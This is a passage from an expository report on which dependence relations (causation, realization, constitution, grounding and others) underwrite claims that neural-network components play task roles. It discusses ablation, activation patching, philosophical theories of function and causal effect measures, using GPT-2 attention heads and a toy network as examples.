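# Dependence relations for assigning task roles to neural network components

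## What it takes to give a component a role in a task

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output through many simple arithmetical steps. The numbers it uses in those steps, called weights, are set by a training process rather than by a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to explain the behaviour of trained networks from their internal workings. Many of its findings are role claims, such as that one neuron detects curves or that another part of a network copies a name from earlier in a sentence. A role claim links the activity of a component, a small part of the network, to the network's performing a task. Philosophers call such links dependence relations and distinguish several kinds. A fire depends on the spark that caused it. A crew's rowing depends on the rowers' strokes, but the strokes do not happen first and then cause the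 rowing. The choice of relation matters for role claims because a component can stand in one relation to a task but not another.

### Components and their activity

GPT-2 small, a language model that interpretability researchers have studied closely, illustrates the components involved. It predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from the tokens before it. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, describe the model as having twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads, which are units that move information from one token's position to another's. Layers of neurons sit between the attention layers. Each layer reads from a running set of numbers, the residual stream, and adds its output to it. At the end, the model converts the stream at the last position into a score, or logit, for every token that could come next.

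In this report, a component is any part of a network that someone might assign a role to: a neuron, an attention head, a layer, a direction in activation space, or a set of these. Its activity is the values it takes, or the operation it carries out, while the network runs on an input. Activity varies from run to run, though the weights stay the same.

How to divide a network into components is an open problem. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) report in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that single neurons and attention heads often respond to several unrelated things, so many researchers now look for directions that run across many neurons. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question whether a single true decomposition exists. In their view, different decompositions serve different purposes, such as controlling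 outputs or detecting deception. Anyone who claims that a component has a role can avoid this dispute by specifying the component, but still has to explain what it contributes.

### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers mostly test a component's role by changing its activity in the middle of a run and watching the output. Ablation replaces the activity with an uninformative value, the crudest being zero. Wang and colleagues found that zero gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the network rely on a component's average value as a constant offset. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, repeats the warning. Wang and colleagues instead used mean ablation, which substitutes the component's average over a reference set of inputs. This removes whatever varies across that set and keeps whatever is constant. If a head always outputs a name, its average still carries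 the information that a name is due, but not which name.

Activation patching replaces a component's activity on one input with its activity on another. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The researcher first runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the internal activations. Then she runs it on the Colosseum prompt, overwrites one component's activity with the saved value, and measures how far the output moves from Rome towards Paris. The formal definition in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) follows the same procedure, in which the model runs normally up to the chosen component, whose value is replaced with the one from the other input before the computation continues. The two prompts share a language, a sentence form and a type of answer (a place),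 so the patch tests only what depends on the landmark. An ablation would also disturb information about these shared features.

Papers use "patching" and "ablation" differently. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats patching as one type of ablation, while Heimersheim and Nanda treat zero and mean ablation as types of patching. The difference matters little as long as one knows which value replaced the original.

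The conclusions drawn from patching depend heavily on the direction of the patch. Suppose a clean prompt elicits the behaviour and a corrupted prompt does not. Noising copies corrupted activity into the clean run to test whether the component's normal activity is necessary to keep the behaviour going. Denoising copies clean activity into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda show how much the results of the two tests can differ, using a toy circuit in which component C is on if either A or B is on. Corrupting only one of A and B leaves C on, because the other is still on, while restoring either one in a corrupted run turns C back on. If C instead needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, and restoring only one does not bring it back.

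*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves a related result for weight ablations in an idealised model with redundant carriers of the same information. Patching any single carrier can flip the network's decision even though no single ablation does. A researcher would therefore report a component as powerful if they used only patching, and as dispensable if they used only ablation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) criticises a common overstatement, in which researchers patch a set of components, see the behaviour change, and claim to have found the mechanism. The experiment shows only that the set is sufficient to shift the output on average. Other pathways might also be sufficient, and the behaviour might survive without the set.

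### Why researchers name roles

Even a complete table of intervention effects would show only how important each component is, and researchers also want to know what each component does. Wang and colleagues studied a model that had to supply the missing last word of sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is "Mary". Using a variant of patching that isolates a head's direct influence on the output, they found three heads that strongly raised the score of the right name over the wrong one. At that point they knew that the heads mattered, but not yet what the heads did.

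So they looked at where the heads attend, and found that on average 59 per cent of the attention went to the right name. The more a head attended to a name, the more strongly it tended to write in favour of that name, with a correlation above 0.81. Finally, they computed what each head would write if it attended perfectly to a given name, and checked whether that name was among the five top-scoring tokens. Over many names, it was in more than 95 per cent of cases, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. On this evidence, they called the heads Name Mover Heads, because the heads attend to a name and copy it to the output.

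The label supports predictions that the importance score does not, such as what the head will write when the sentence contains other names. Sharkey and colleagues hold that a good description of a component should let researchers predict the component's activity on new inputs and the downstream effects of ablating it. They recommend describing a role both by what makes the component activate and by what happens afterwards. They also insist that any such description starts as a hypothesis, and regret that the field has often presented hypotheses as conclusions.

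Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, describe the difficulty as a gap between causal relevance and causal role, since the same intervention effect can fit several accounts of what a component does. In their zebra finch example, briefly silencing a song region disrupts singing at once, while destroying the region causes only a temporary deficit. The sudden silencing disturbs downstream circuits, so the immediate loss of song is poor evidence about what the region itself does.

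Neuroscience has an even starker case of too many candidate functions. In a series of experiments, researchers put mice in one setting and later, while the mice learned to fear a second setting, activated cells that had been active in the first. These cells were in the dentate gyrus, part of the hippocampus. The mice later froze in the first setting, where nothing bad had happened to them. The researchers concluded that the cells store memories. Mace (2025), in *Function Ascription Practices in Circuit Interventions*, counts at least six functions that fit the same results. Two of them, storing a memory and indexing a memory stored elsewhere, are mutually exclusive. Better experiments can shorten such a list, but they cannot settle what it means for a function on it to be the component's contribution to the task. Settling that requires looking at the form of the claim itself.

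### The form of a role claim

In 1972 the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt proposed a general form for statements of function. Wimsatt (1997), in *Functional Organization, Functional Analogy, and Functional Inference*, abbreviates it as F[B(i), S, E, P, T] = to do C, which means that, according to theory T, the function of behaviour B of item i, in system S and environment E, relative to purpose P, is to bring about consequence C. Barack (2024), in *Context and Neural Function*, adapts this to the brain: the function of activity φ of part P, in system S and context C, is to Φ for goal Ψ. Here φ is what the part does, described physically, and Φ is the function it performs by doing so.

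The two authors use some of the same letters for different things, so the table lines up their notation. The last column applies the schema to a Name Mover Head, a case that neither author discusses.

| Slot | Barack | Wimsatt | A Name Mover Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part | P | i | one attention head |
| Activity | φ | B | attending to "Mary" and adding certain numbers to the residual stream |
| System | S | S | GPT-2 small |
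| Context | C | E | sentences of the Mary-and-John type |
| Function | Φ | C | copying the name to the output |
| Goal | Ψ | P | giving the right name the higher score |
| Background theory | (unstated) | T | what is known about how transformers compute |

Two features of Wimsatt's account carry over to networks. First, he assigns functions primarily to behaviours and only secondarily to objects. The fine blood vessels near a mammal's skin belong to both the system that regulates its temperature and the one that circulates its blood. They widen and narrow to regulate temperature, and they let nutrients and waste pass through their walls as part of circulation. Asking for "the" function of the vessels therefore invites confusion. The same confusion arises for an attention head that takes part in several tasks, and this is the reason for attaching roles to a component's activity. Second, he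 notes that parts fulfilling their functions help the system fulfil its own but do not guarantee that it will. For example, a Name Mover Head can copy "Mary" accurately in a run where the model still ranks "John" higher.

The word "function" has several senses. Wimsatt lists three found in biology: helping a system regulate itself, playing some role (presumably causal) in its operation, and being something that natural selection favours or maintains. He adopts the third, while Barack stays neutral. Mace follows the philosopher Robert Cummins in treating a part's function as a capacity that stands out because it helps explain a capacity of the larger system. A task role in this report is closest to Cummins's idea and involves no assumption about history. It is what a component's activity contributes, in a given network and context, to a goal state, which is the condition that counts as the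 task being done.

### The gap in the schema

That definition depends on the word "contributes", and so does Barack's schema. He says that the part's functioning "contributes to, aids in, or helps" the system's pursuit of its goal. He does not define these verbs, and does not need to, because his topic is how functions vary with context. But deciding whether a given component has a role requires knowing what relation they describe.

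Causation is the natural first guess. Wimsatt describes C as a causal consequence of the behaviour, so the step from activity to function is causal by definition. His formula leaves open the further step, from function to goal, and whether causation fits there depends on what one takes the goal to be. If the goal state is an event at the end of a run, the moment when "Mary" has the higher score, then the head's activity is an earlier, separate event and can cause it, as a spark causes a fire. If the goal is instead the model's doing the task, the entire passage from sentence to answer, then the head's activity is part of the process it is supposed to contribute to, as with the rowers, and most philosophers deny that a part of a process causes the whole process.

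A third way to take the goal is as the fact that the right name has the higher score. This fact holds because the right name's logit is, say, 15 and the other name's is 12. That "because" is not causal either, since nothing happens between the logits having those values and one being higher.

The literature supports more than one of these views. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the word "mechanistic" in the field's name to causal mechanisms, functions that transform some variables of a model into others, but they observe that current work in the field rarely mentions causality. Mace writes that to localize a function in a part is to posit an "interlevel relation", in which the function is fulfilled in the same place and at the same time as the part's activity. This seems much closer to the example of the rowers than to that of the spark.

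### Six candidate relations

Six relations are serious candidates for what "contributes to" could mean:

- Causation: changing the component's activity would change whether the goal state comes about.
- Realization: the component plays the part of one variable in a simpler algorithm for the task, so that interventions on the component match interventions on that variable (researchers call the mapping a causal abstraction).
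- Parthood: the component is a part of the thing that does the task.
- Mechanistic constitution: the component's activity is one of the organized activities that together make up the doing of the task.
- Supervenience: there can be no difference in whether the goal state holds without some difference in the activity of the components.
- Grounding: the fact that the task counts as done holds in virtue of facts about the component's activity.

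The six relations differ in what they connect and in their logical behaviour. A relation is asymmetric if it never holds in both directions between the same two things, and transitive if, whenever it holds from A to B and from B to C, it also holds from A to C. No published study seems to compare all six for neural networks. The table entries below give the usual positions in philosophy or follow from the definitions, and philosophers dispute more of them than the table can show.

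| Relation | What it connects | Takes time? | Asymmetric? | Transitive? | Comes in degrees? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | events, or variables in a causal model | normally, with the cause first | yes | disputed; not if causing means making a difference | yes, as size of effect |
| Realization | variables of a detailed model and a variable of a simpler one | no | only if the second model really is simpler | yes, if the match is exact | yes, if approximate matches count |
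| Parthood | objects, sometimes processes | no | yes, if the part is less than the whole | yes, on the standard theory | no |
| Mechanistic constitution | the activity of a part and the activity of the whole | no; both go on together | yes, as usually defined | disputed | usually not |
| Supervenience | families of properties | no | no | yes | no |
| Grounding | facts | no | yes, on the standard view | yes, on the standard view | no, though a ground may be partial |

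Researchers who call one head more important than another need a relation that comes in degrees, and parthood does not. Supervenience can run in both directions. For example, two circles cannot differ in area without differing in radius, or in radius without differing in area. So knowing that one thing supervenes on another is not enough to establish which depends on which.

### The example network

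A network small enough to check by hand makes it possible to compare the relations on equal terms. Its input x is either 0 or 1. It has four components, and an output y that adds up three of them:

- a = x
- b = max(0, x − a)
- c = x
- d = −0.3x
- y = a + b + d

The expression max(0, x − a) equals x − a when that is positive and 0 otherwise, a standard cut-off in real networks. The output does not take c as an input. The goal state is "y above 0.5", and it is wanted when x = 1. The two normal runs give the following results.

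| x | a | b | c | d | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −0.3 | 0.7 |

When x = 1, the output is 1 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.7, which is above the threshold, and when x = 0 the output is 0, so the network does its task.

Each component has a nickname that describes only its wiring and normal values, not its role. Component a is called the main carrier because everything positive in y comes from it in the run with x = 1.

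Component b is a silent backup. It is 0 in both normal runs because a always equals x, so the difference between them is 0. Forcing a to 0 while x stayed at 1 would raise b to 1. This also shows why the table lists difference-making as not transitive. Changing x changes a, and changing a while x stays at 1 changes b, yet changing x and letting the network run normally leaves b at 0. Wang and colleagues found comparable components in GPT-2 small, called Backup Name Mover Heads, which do not normally move the name to the output but begin to do so when the regular Name Mover Heads are knocked out.

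Component c is an unused copy. Its values match those of a in every normal run, so anyone inspecting c could read off the input without error, but no path leads from c to y. Hu and colleagues give real examples of this pattern, in which language models encode linguistic properties that their task does not require.

Component d is a suppressor because it lowers y by 0.3 exactly when y should be high. Its counterparts in GPT-2 small are two Negative Name Mover Heads, which lower the model's score for the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that these heads help the model hedge, which would reduce its training loss when its answer is wrong.

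## How the goal state and the context are specified

Component d of the example network lowers the output when it should be high, but whether this is harmful depends on what counts as success. A simple test of d's contribution, the same for every goal, is to set d to 0, let the rest of the network run, and see whether the goal state changes. With x = 1, this raises the output y from 0.7 to 1.0. Both values are above 0.5, so d is irrelevant to the goal "y above 0.5". If the goal is a high value of y, d lowers it by 0.3. If the threshold were 0.8 instead of 0.5, removing d would turn a failure into a success.

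### Three kinds of goal state

The narrowest kind of goal state is an output on one input, such as "Mary" getting a higher logit than "John" at the end of one sentence. A broader kind is a score over a set of inputs, such as the percentage of sentences the model gets right or the average gap between the two names' logits. The broadest is the training objective, which for a language model is roughly to give high probability to the actual next token, averaged over a very large body of text.

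Component d can get a different verdict under each. Suppose that x = 1 is a storm warning, that a storm follows it seven times in ten and never follows x = 0, and that training penalised the squared difference between y and the outcome (1 for a storm, 0 for none). With d in place, y is 0.7 after a warning, and the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Without d, y is 1.0 and the expected penalty is 0.7 × 0² + 0.3 × 1² = 0.30. So d makes the network a better forecaster. The table assumes the two inputs are equally common.

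| Goal state | With d | With d set to 0 | Effect of d |
|---|---|---|---|
| y above 0.5 on the input x = 1 | 0.7, so yes | 1.0, so yes | none |
| a large average distance from 0.5 on the correct side, over both inputs | 0.35 | 0.50 | harmful |
| a low average training penalty, over both inputs | 0.105 | 0.15 | helpful |

Something similar seems to happen in language models. Earlier research has found attention heads that lower the scores of words from the context when previous layers have predicted them too strongly. These heads also lower the scores of some correct answers, but overall they bring the model's confidence closer to its accuracy.

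Even two scores over the same inputs can disagree about whether a component helps. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (Han-yu Wang, 2026) reports an example. Pythia-410M, a small open language model, read four pairs of digits, each labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, and had to label a fifth pair. Wang measured the correct label's lead, meaning its log-probability minus that of the wrong label. Setting eleven attention heads to zero cut the average lead by 0.14 nats (natural-logarithm units), which suggests that the heads help slightly. But it also raised accuracy from 55.6 to 64.0 per cent, which suggests that they do considerable harm.

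The average lead and the number of correct answers can move in opposite directions when a few large changes outweigh many small ones. If an ablation changes the leads on three prompts from −0.1, −0.1 and 3 to 0.1, 0.1 and 2, the average falls from 0.93 to 0.73 while the number of correct answers rises from one to three. Both measures are valid, so anyone who claims that the heads "help" has to specify which one they mean.

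Researchers can also disagree about where the goal comes from. *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument* (Rumana, 2025) contrasts two conceptions of a task. A task can be what a mechanism does or has the function of doing, or it can be set by a concrete situation that makes some responses right and others wrong, whatever the mechanism does. Training rewarded GPT-2 small for predicting text, for example, and researchers later picked out the Mary-and-John sentences as a task. Anyone who wants the goal to come from the network itself will prefer next-token prediction, while on the second conception the sentence alone makes "Mary" the right answer.

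### Two theories of function

The two main philosophical theories of what it is to have a function treat goals differently. The causal-role theory ties a function to whatever capacity of the larger system one wants to explain. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) holds that x functions as a φ in system s, relative to an analysis A of s's capacity to ψ, just in case x is capable of φ-ing in s and A appropriately and adequately accounts for s's capacity to ψ, in part by appealing to x's capacity to φ. In his example of an assembly line, a worker can do many things, and the worker's function is whichever of them explains how the line makes its product. If the line makes several products, the worker's skill may matter to one of them and be irrelevant to another.

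Under the definition, component a has the function of carrying the input, relative to an account of how the example network gets y above 0.5. Component d has no function relative to that account, but it has one relative to an account of how the network forecasts storms. Component c has no function relative to either account, since no sensible explanation of y includes it. Component b, the silent backup, has a function only if the capacity being explained is the capacity to keep working after damage.

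Cummins also argues that a part can have a function without being necessary. His left kidney has the function of removing waste from his blood, although his right kidney could do this alone. By the same argument, the main carrier can have a function even though b could take over from it.

An obvious worry is that such a theory assigns functions too freely. Cummins imagines someone who explains the noise of the circulatory system by the noises of its parts, which would make throbbing a function of the heart. He answers that an analysis is interesting when the parts' capacities are simpler than the whole's and different in kind, and when the organization of the parts explains much of the whole's capacity, though he admits that this is a matter of degree.

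More important here, his theory also leaves the dependence relation open. He writes that the organized exercise of the simpler capacities "results in or amounts to" the exercise of the complex one. "Results in" describes a cause, while "amounts to" describes something closer to the way the rowers' strokes make up the rowing. So despite its name, a causal-role function is compatible with more than one of the six relations.

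The selected-effect theory defines a thing's function by its history. Larry Wright proposed in the 1970s that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there, and Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the idea in terms of natural selection. For example, the function of zebra stripes is to deter biting flies if zebras have stripes because stripes deterred flies from earlier zebras. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that such theories usually allow functions to come from natural selection or "some other similar process". One attraction of the theory is that it allows for malfunction, because a part can have a function it currently can't perform, whereas on Cummins's formula a part that loses the capacity also loses the function.

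### Whether gradient training counts as selection

Training by gradient descent measures the network's error on some examples and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would reduce that error. This does not look much like natural selection, because there is one network rather than a competing population, nothing reproduces, and no process removes the less successful networks.

A looser version of the selected effects theory comes closer. *A generalized selected effects theory of function* (Garson 2016) defines a function as an activity that contributed to its bearer's differential reproduction or differential retention within a population, so outlasting the alternatives is enough, even without reproducing. The population requirement partly serves to exclude cases like rocks on a beach, where hard rocks outlast soft ones but nobody thinks hardness has a function. *Functions and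 Populations* (Garson 2024) defines a population as a collection of individuals that affect one another's chances of persisting or reproducing.

There is some case for treating the components of a network as such a population. Once component a carries the input to y, little error remains for the other components to correct, so training changes them less. Some training methods also steadily shrink weights that the error signal doesn't maintain. But all the weights survive training, and only their values change. To apply Garson's definition, one would have to treat patterns of weights as the individuals that persist or vanish, and it isn't obvious how to count those.

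Two other routes avoid this difficulty. *Teleological Explanations and Selective Mechanisms* defends a minimal account of selection based on differential reinforcement, with biological regulation as its main case. Gradient training looks like a good candidate for selection on that account, since it strengthens whatever reduces the error. The other route is Millikan's own theory, which, as Roloff explains in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, can give a new trait a function without selection for that specific trait. The function derives from that of whatever produced the trait. People copied and kept gradient descent because it yields networks that predict well, so a head might inherit a function from the training procedure even if training is not itself selection.

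Philosophers have applied selection-based theories to artificial networks, but whether the theories fit is unsettled. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) argues that language models face serious and neglected difficulties in meeting the selection-history criterion. It also concludes that the first round of training and later fine-tuning give a model's internal states different contents. If that is right, a component's function could depend on which stage of training shaped it.

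The two theories differ most on components that training shaped for one task but that are now used for another. Suppose that training gave the example network its d because d improved storm forecasts, and that an engineer now uses the network as an on-off switch with a threshold of 0.5. If training counts as selection, d still has the function of tempering forecasts but has no function in the switch. On the causal-role theory, d also has no function in the switch, but this is because d does nothing that explains how the switch works.

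Now suppose the engineer connects a second output to c, the unused copy. On the causal-role theory, c acquires a function immediately, but on the selected-effect theory it has none until further training strengthens or preserves c because of what c does for that output. The causal-role theory is the useful one for finding out what a network is doing today, while the selected-effect theory explains why the component is there.

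### Competence, performance and two kinds of context

The context needs to be specified as well as the goal, because the same component may behave differently on different inputs. Barack describes a dispute about this in neuroscience. Neurons in the visual area MT signal motion in some scenes and depth in others, with the same pattern of firing. Contextualists say that the function of a brain part changes with the context, while invariantists say that it has the same functions in every context.

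Barack tries to reconcile them by separating competence from performance. A part has the competence for a function if it has the capacity to perform it, even while it is doing something else or nothing. MT can be competent to signal both motion and depth in every context, though which function it performs depends on the scene. Learning is one possible source of competence, and an occasional failure does not remove a capacity that learning has established.

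Contextualists can reply, in an argument Barack takes from the philosopher Daniel Burnston, that we assign functions to explain what a part contributes to behaviour, and that only performed functions contribute anything. Barack answers that neuroscientists want to explain general patterns as well as single episodes, and a generalization has to hold despite some failures. Mace also objects that contextualists have no satisfying account of how to assign functions except by stipulation.

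Assigning functions by competence is difficult when a part has opposite effects in different contexts. In rats, some sites in the middle of the nucleus accumbens, a region involved in motivation, produce appetite in a quiet, home-like setting and fear in a noisy one. If functions hold in all contexts, the same activity has the function of producing both appetite and fear. Saying that it produces "one or the other" avoids the contradiction but gives little information about what the activity does.

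Barack responds by recognising two contexts in every claim about function. The part-context is the situation the part is actually in, including the mechanisms and pathways that give it its competences. The function-context is the situation in which we assess the function. His example is a car's piston, which compresses a mixture of fuel and air to speed the car up but can also compress plain air to slow it down. While the car accelerates, the piston has the function of compressing plain air in the context of braking, but not in the context of accelerating. It has that function even if the car does not brake.

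The distinction extends naturally to attention heads, although Barack does not discuss them. A Name Mover Head in GPT-2 small can have the function of copying names in the context of Mary-and-John sentences even while the model is processing a weather report. The weights and connections belong to the part-context, and the kind of prompt belongs to the function-context. Fine-tuning that stopped later layers from using the head's output would change the part-context and could remove the competence. Similarly, b in the example network is competent to carry the input when a is silent, even if a is never silent.

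### Heads that change their effect with the task

Two studies from 2026 show how much a head's effect can vary while its weights stay the same. In *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) told models whether a small diagram had an arrow from A to B, from B to C, and from A to C. For the same set of facts, one instruction asked whether the two-step path from A through B to C existed, and the other asked about the direct arrow from A to C.

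The experiment used three attention heads and one later point in the residual stream in each of five open-weight models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. A head's influence is the response measured later in the network when the head's output is pushed a fixed distance in both directions. In the smallest model, the first head's influence on the second went from −0.0145 under the path question to 0.001 under the direct question, while its influence on the third rose from 0.0107 to 0.0238.

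They also measured importance, which is how much the correct answer's lead falls under mean ablation. In the four models where they compared the two, influence patterns changed more between tasks than importance patterns did. This comparison is limited because the residual-stream point made up at least 97.8 per cent of the importance pattern (by squared size), and two of the four models showed the reverse when they looked at the three heads alone.

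In the second experiment, one instruction was to read fact 1 and the other was to read fact 2. The researchers left the written instruction unchanged and edited the model's internal state at an early layer, adding the average difference in activity between the two instructions. In both Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, this edit switched the answer on all 512 prompts where the instructions called for opposite answers, while random edits of the same kind switched none. The edit also changed the heads' responses. When the written instruction was to read fact 1, the share of the third head's response that went to fact 2 rose by 97.1 percentage points in Gemma and 91.8 in Qwen.

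Yet restoring the second or third head to its unedited output recovered less than 2 per cent of the shift in the answer. Both heads track the task closely, but neither alone does much to produce the switched answer.

A contextualist can say that the third head's function is to respond to fact 1 in one context and to fact 2 in another. Because the prompt stayed the same in the experiment, she must include the model's internal state in the context, and a role claim that specifies only the prompt's wording is incomplete. An invariantist can say that the head was always competent to respond to either fact, because the weights did not change, and that the edit altered only the function-context. She might also propose a single function, responding to whichever fact the current task requires. This fits the results for these two tasks, but nobody has yet shown that it would predict the head's behaviour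 on a task with a different structure.

Wang found heads whose effect appears to change sign. The study used three Pythia models and two families of rules for labelling pairs of digits. Rules in one family compared the digits with each other or with a cut-off, and rules in the other depended on whether the digits' sum was divisible by a given number. Wang first looked for heads whose output depended on the labels in the examples. He then changed the hidden rule while keeping the final pair of digits the same, and tested whether each head's direct contribution moved the answer towards or away from the correct label. He called heads that supported the correct label "writers" and heads that opposed it "cancellers".

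On 500 new prompts per setting, zeroing the cancellers raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family, while zeroing the writers lowered it by 0.6 to 23.4 points. In Pythia-410M, on the comparison rules, removing the writers lowered the correct label's average lead by 0.25 nats and removing the cancellers raised it by 0.29. Removing both barely changed it, so a researcher who ablated only the whole set would have concluded that it did nothing. The accuracy gains from removing cancellers are a little less secure than the zeroing results suggest, because the changes under mean ablation ranged from −0.2 to +7.4 points. The models were also poor at the task before ablation, choosing the correct label out of two only 54.6 to 60.8 per cent of the time.

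Wang then tested the same Pythia-410M heads on word tasks. When the task was to give a word's opposite, zeroing the six cancellers from the comparison rules lowered the correct answer's logit by 1.56, so the group supported the correct answer. The group still suppressed the correct answer when the task was to name a country's capital. One head in layer 11 opposed the correct label under both families of rules but slightly supported correct opposites, whose logit fell by 0.069 when Wang zeroed the head. It had almost no effect on capitals.

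The three cancellers from the divisibility rules are all among the six from the comparison rules, and zeroing those three alone had no clear effect on opposites. The large reversal therefore depends on the other three heads or on the combination, and does not show that all six reversed their roles. Wang also used different measures for the two kinds of task. On the labelling tasks he compared the correct label with its rival, but on the word tasks he tracked only the correct word's logit. An ablation that lowered every word's logit by 1.56 would lower this second measure without changing the model's predictions.

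On the contextualist reading, the layer-11 head has the function of opposing the correct answer in one task and supporting it in another, and there is no further fact about what it is for. One of the invariantist's two options is to follow Barack's treatment of the rats and say that the head always has both competences, each tied to its own function-context. This view is consistent, but it may have to add a competence for every new task that someone tests, and it doesn't predict which competence will come next.

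Her better option is to look for one operation that helps with some goals and hinders others, as d does in the example network. There is slight evidence of such an operation. When Wang kept the head's attention fixed but shuffled the information it read from different positions, 82 per cent of its direct push against the correct label disappeared under the comparison rules, and 52 per cent under the divisibility rules. The opposition therefore depends on what the head reads and where. But Wang does not identify an operation that would produce both the opposition and the support, and until someone does, the invariantist reading of this head is a hypothesis.

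## Causal dependence: the component makes a difference to the outcome

The experiments on heads that change their effect with the task measured causal dependence, because they all altered a component and observed the effect on the answer. The idea behind such tests comes from philosophy. David Lewis proposed in 1973 that an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred, as *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) recounts. The main carrier a in the example network fails this test. If a had been 0 when x was 1, b would have taken over and y would still have been 0.7. Yet everything positive in y came from a, so it would be odd to conclude that a did nothing.

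### Woodward's interventionist account

James Woodward developed an account of causation better suited to experiments, most fully in *Making Things Happen* (2003). On his account, X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of Y's values. The intervention must override X's usual causes, affect Y only through X, and be uncorrelated with other causes of Y. Medical trials need placebos and random assignment to come close to meeting these conditions. They are easy to meet in a neural network, because overwriting a's value cuts a off from x and affects y only through a.

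Woodward distinguishes several kinds of cause. X is a total cause of Y if some intervention on X alone changes Y. X is a direct cause of Y, relative to a chosen set of variables, if some intervention on X changes Y while further interventions hold all the other variables in the set fixed. X can be a direct cause without being a total cause if it influences Y along two routes that cancel. In a standard example, contraceptive pills raise the risk of thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself raises the risk. The pills might therefore leave the overall rate of thrombosis unchanged and still be a direct cause of it.

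By these definitions, a, b and d are all direct causes of y, and c is not a cause of y at all. The silent backup, b, is a cause because setting it to 1 while holding the others fixed raises y to 1.7. The definitions therefore exclude the unused copy, c, but don't distinguish the component that carried the signal from the inactive backup. They cover everything that could change y, while a role claim usually concerns something narrower.

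### Total, direct and indirect effects

Researchers narrow causal dependence by measuring the size of a particular change. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines three such measures. Let Z be the component, z its normal value on the input, z′ its replacement value, and M all the other components, with normal values m. Y is the normal output, and Y(do(...)) is the output after forcing the listed values.

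- Total effect = Y − Y(do(Z = z′)). Later components may react to the change.
- Direct effect = Y − Y(do(Z = z′, M = m)). The other components keep their normal values.
- Indirect effect = Y − Y(do(Z = z, M = m′)). Here Z keeps its normal value, while the others take the values m′ that they would have under the ablation.

McGrath and colleagues subtract in the opposite order, so removing a helpful component gives a negative number. In the order used here, a positive number means the component raises the output. The names also vary between papers. Mueller and colleagues call the first quantity an indirect effect because they ask how much of the input's influence on the output passes through Z.

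When x = 1, setting a to 0 makes b rise to 1, so y is 0 + 1 − 0.3 = 0.7, the same as before, and the total effect of a is 0. Setting a to 0 while holding b at 0 gives y = −0.3, so the direct effect is 0.7 − (−0.3) = 1. Keeping a at 1 while setting b to 1, its value under the ablation, gives y = 1.7, so the indirect effect is 0.7 − 1.7 = −1. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect here because y is a plain sum, but they need not in a network whose components interact in more complicated ways.

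### Actual causes

Philosophers call the relation between a and b preemption, because a produces the outcome and thereby prevents b, the backup, from producing it. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) classifies the backup heads of language models as cases of preemption and warns that any method based on single interventions can miss such causes.

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl designed their definition of actual cause partly to handle such cases. It exists in several versions. In the simplest, which Halpern published in 2015, X = x is an actual cause of an outcome in a given run if three conditions hold:

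1. X has the value x in that run, and the outcome occurs.
2. There is another value x′, and a set W of other variables, such that the outcome would not have occurred if X had been x′ while the variables in W kept the values they had in the run.
3. X is minimal. If X is a group of variables, no smaller group within it meets the first two conditions.

The second condition uses partial interventions, which, as *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) explains, may leave any chosen set of variables undisturbed. For a, let W contain only b. If a had been 0 while b kept its actual value of 0, y would have been −0.3, which is below the threshold. So a = 1 is an actual cause of y being above 0.5. No possible change to b would bring y below the threshold, because b's formula never gives a negative value and any positive value would only raise y further.

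What counts as an actual cause depends on how one describes the outcome. If the outcome is that y equals exactly 0.7, then b = 0 is an actual cause too, because b = 1 would have made y equal 1.7.

The definition treats overdetermination, where two causes operate at once and either would have been enough, differently from preemption. Suppose a network has two identical carriers, each equal to x, and y is their sum. With x = 1, removing either carrier leaves y at 1, whether or not the other is held at its actual value. Neither carrier alone therefore counts as an actual cause of y being above 0.5, but the pair does. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* argues that this is very common in trained networks, where many neurons in a layer act at the same time and some are likely to have similar effects.

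A claim about an actual cause concerns one run, whereas published effects are usually averages over many prompts. In the position paper *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) place these two kinds of claim on different rungs of Pearl's "causal ladder", with correlation on the lowest rung. For example, knowing that an edit raises a model's average refusal rate on harmful requests does not settle which edit would have made it refuse a particular request that it granted. If the network is deterministic, a researcher can at least rerun that request with different edits.

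### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. To apply it to a network, let v(S) be the output when only the components in the set S are running and all the others are set to 0. With n components in total, the Shapley value of component i is

φ(i) = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of components in S. In words, one starts with everything switched off, switches the components on one at a time, records how much the output changes when i comes on, and averages over all possible orders.

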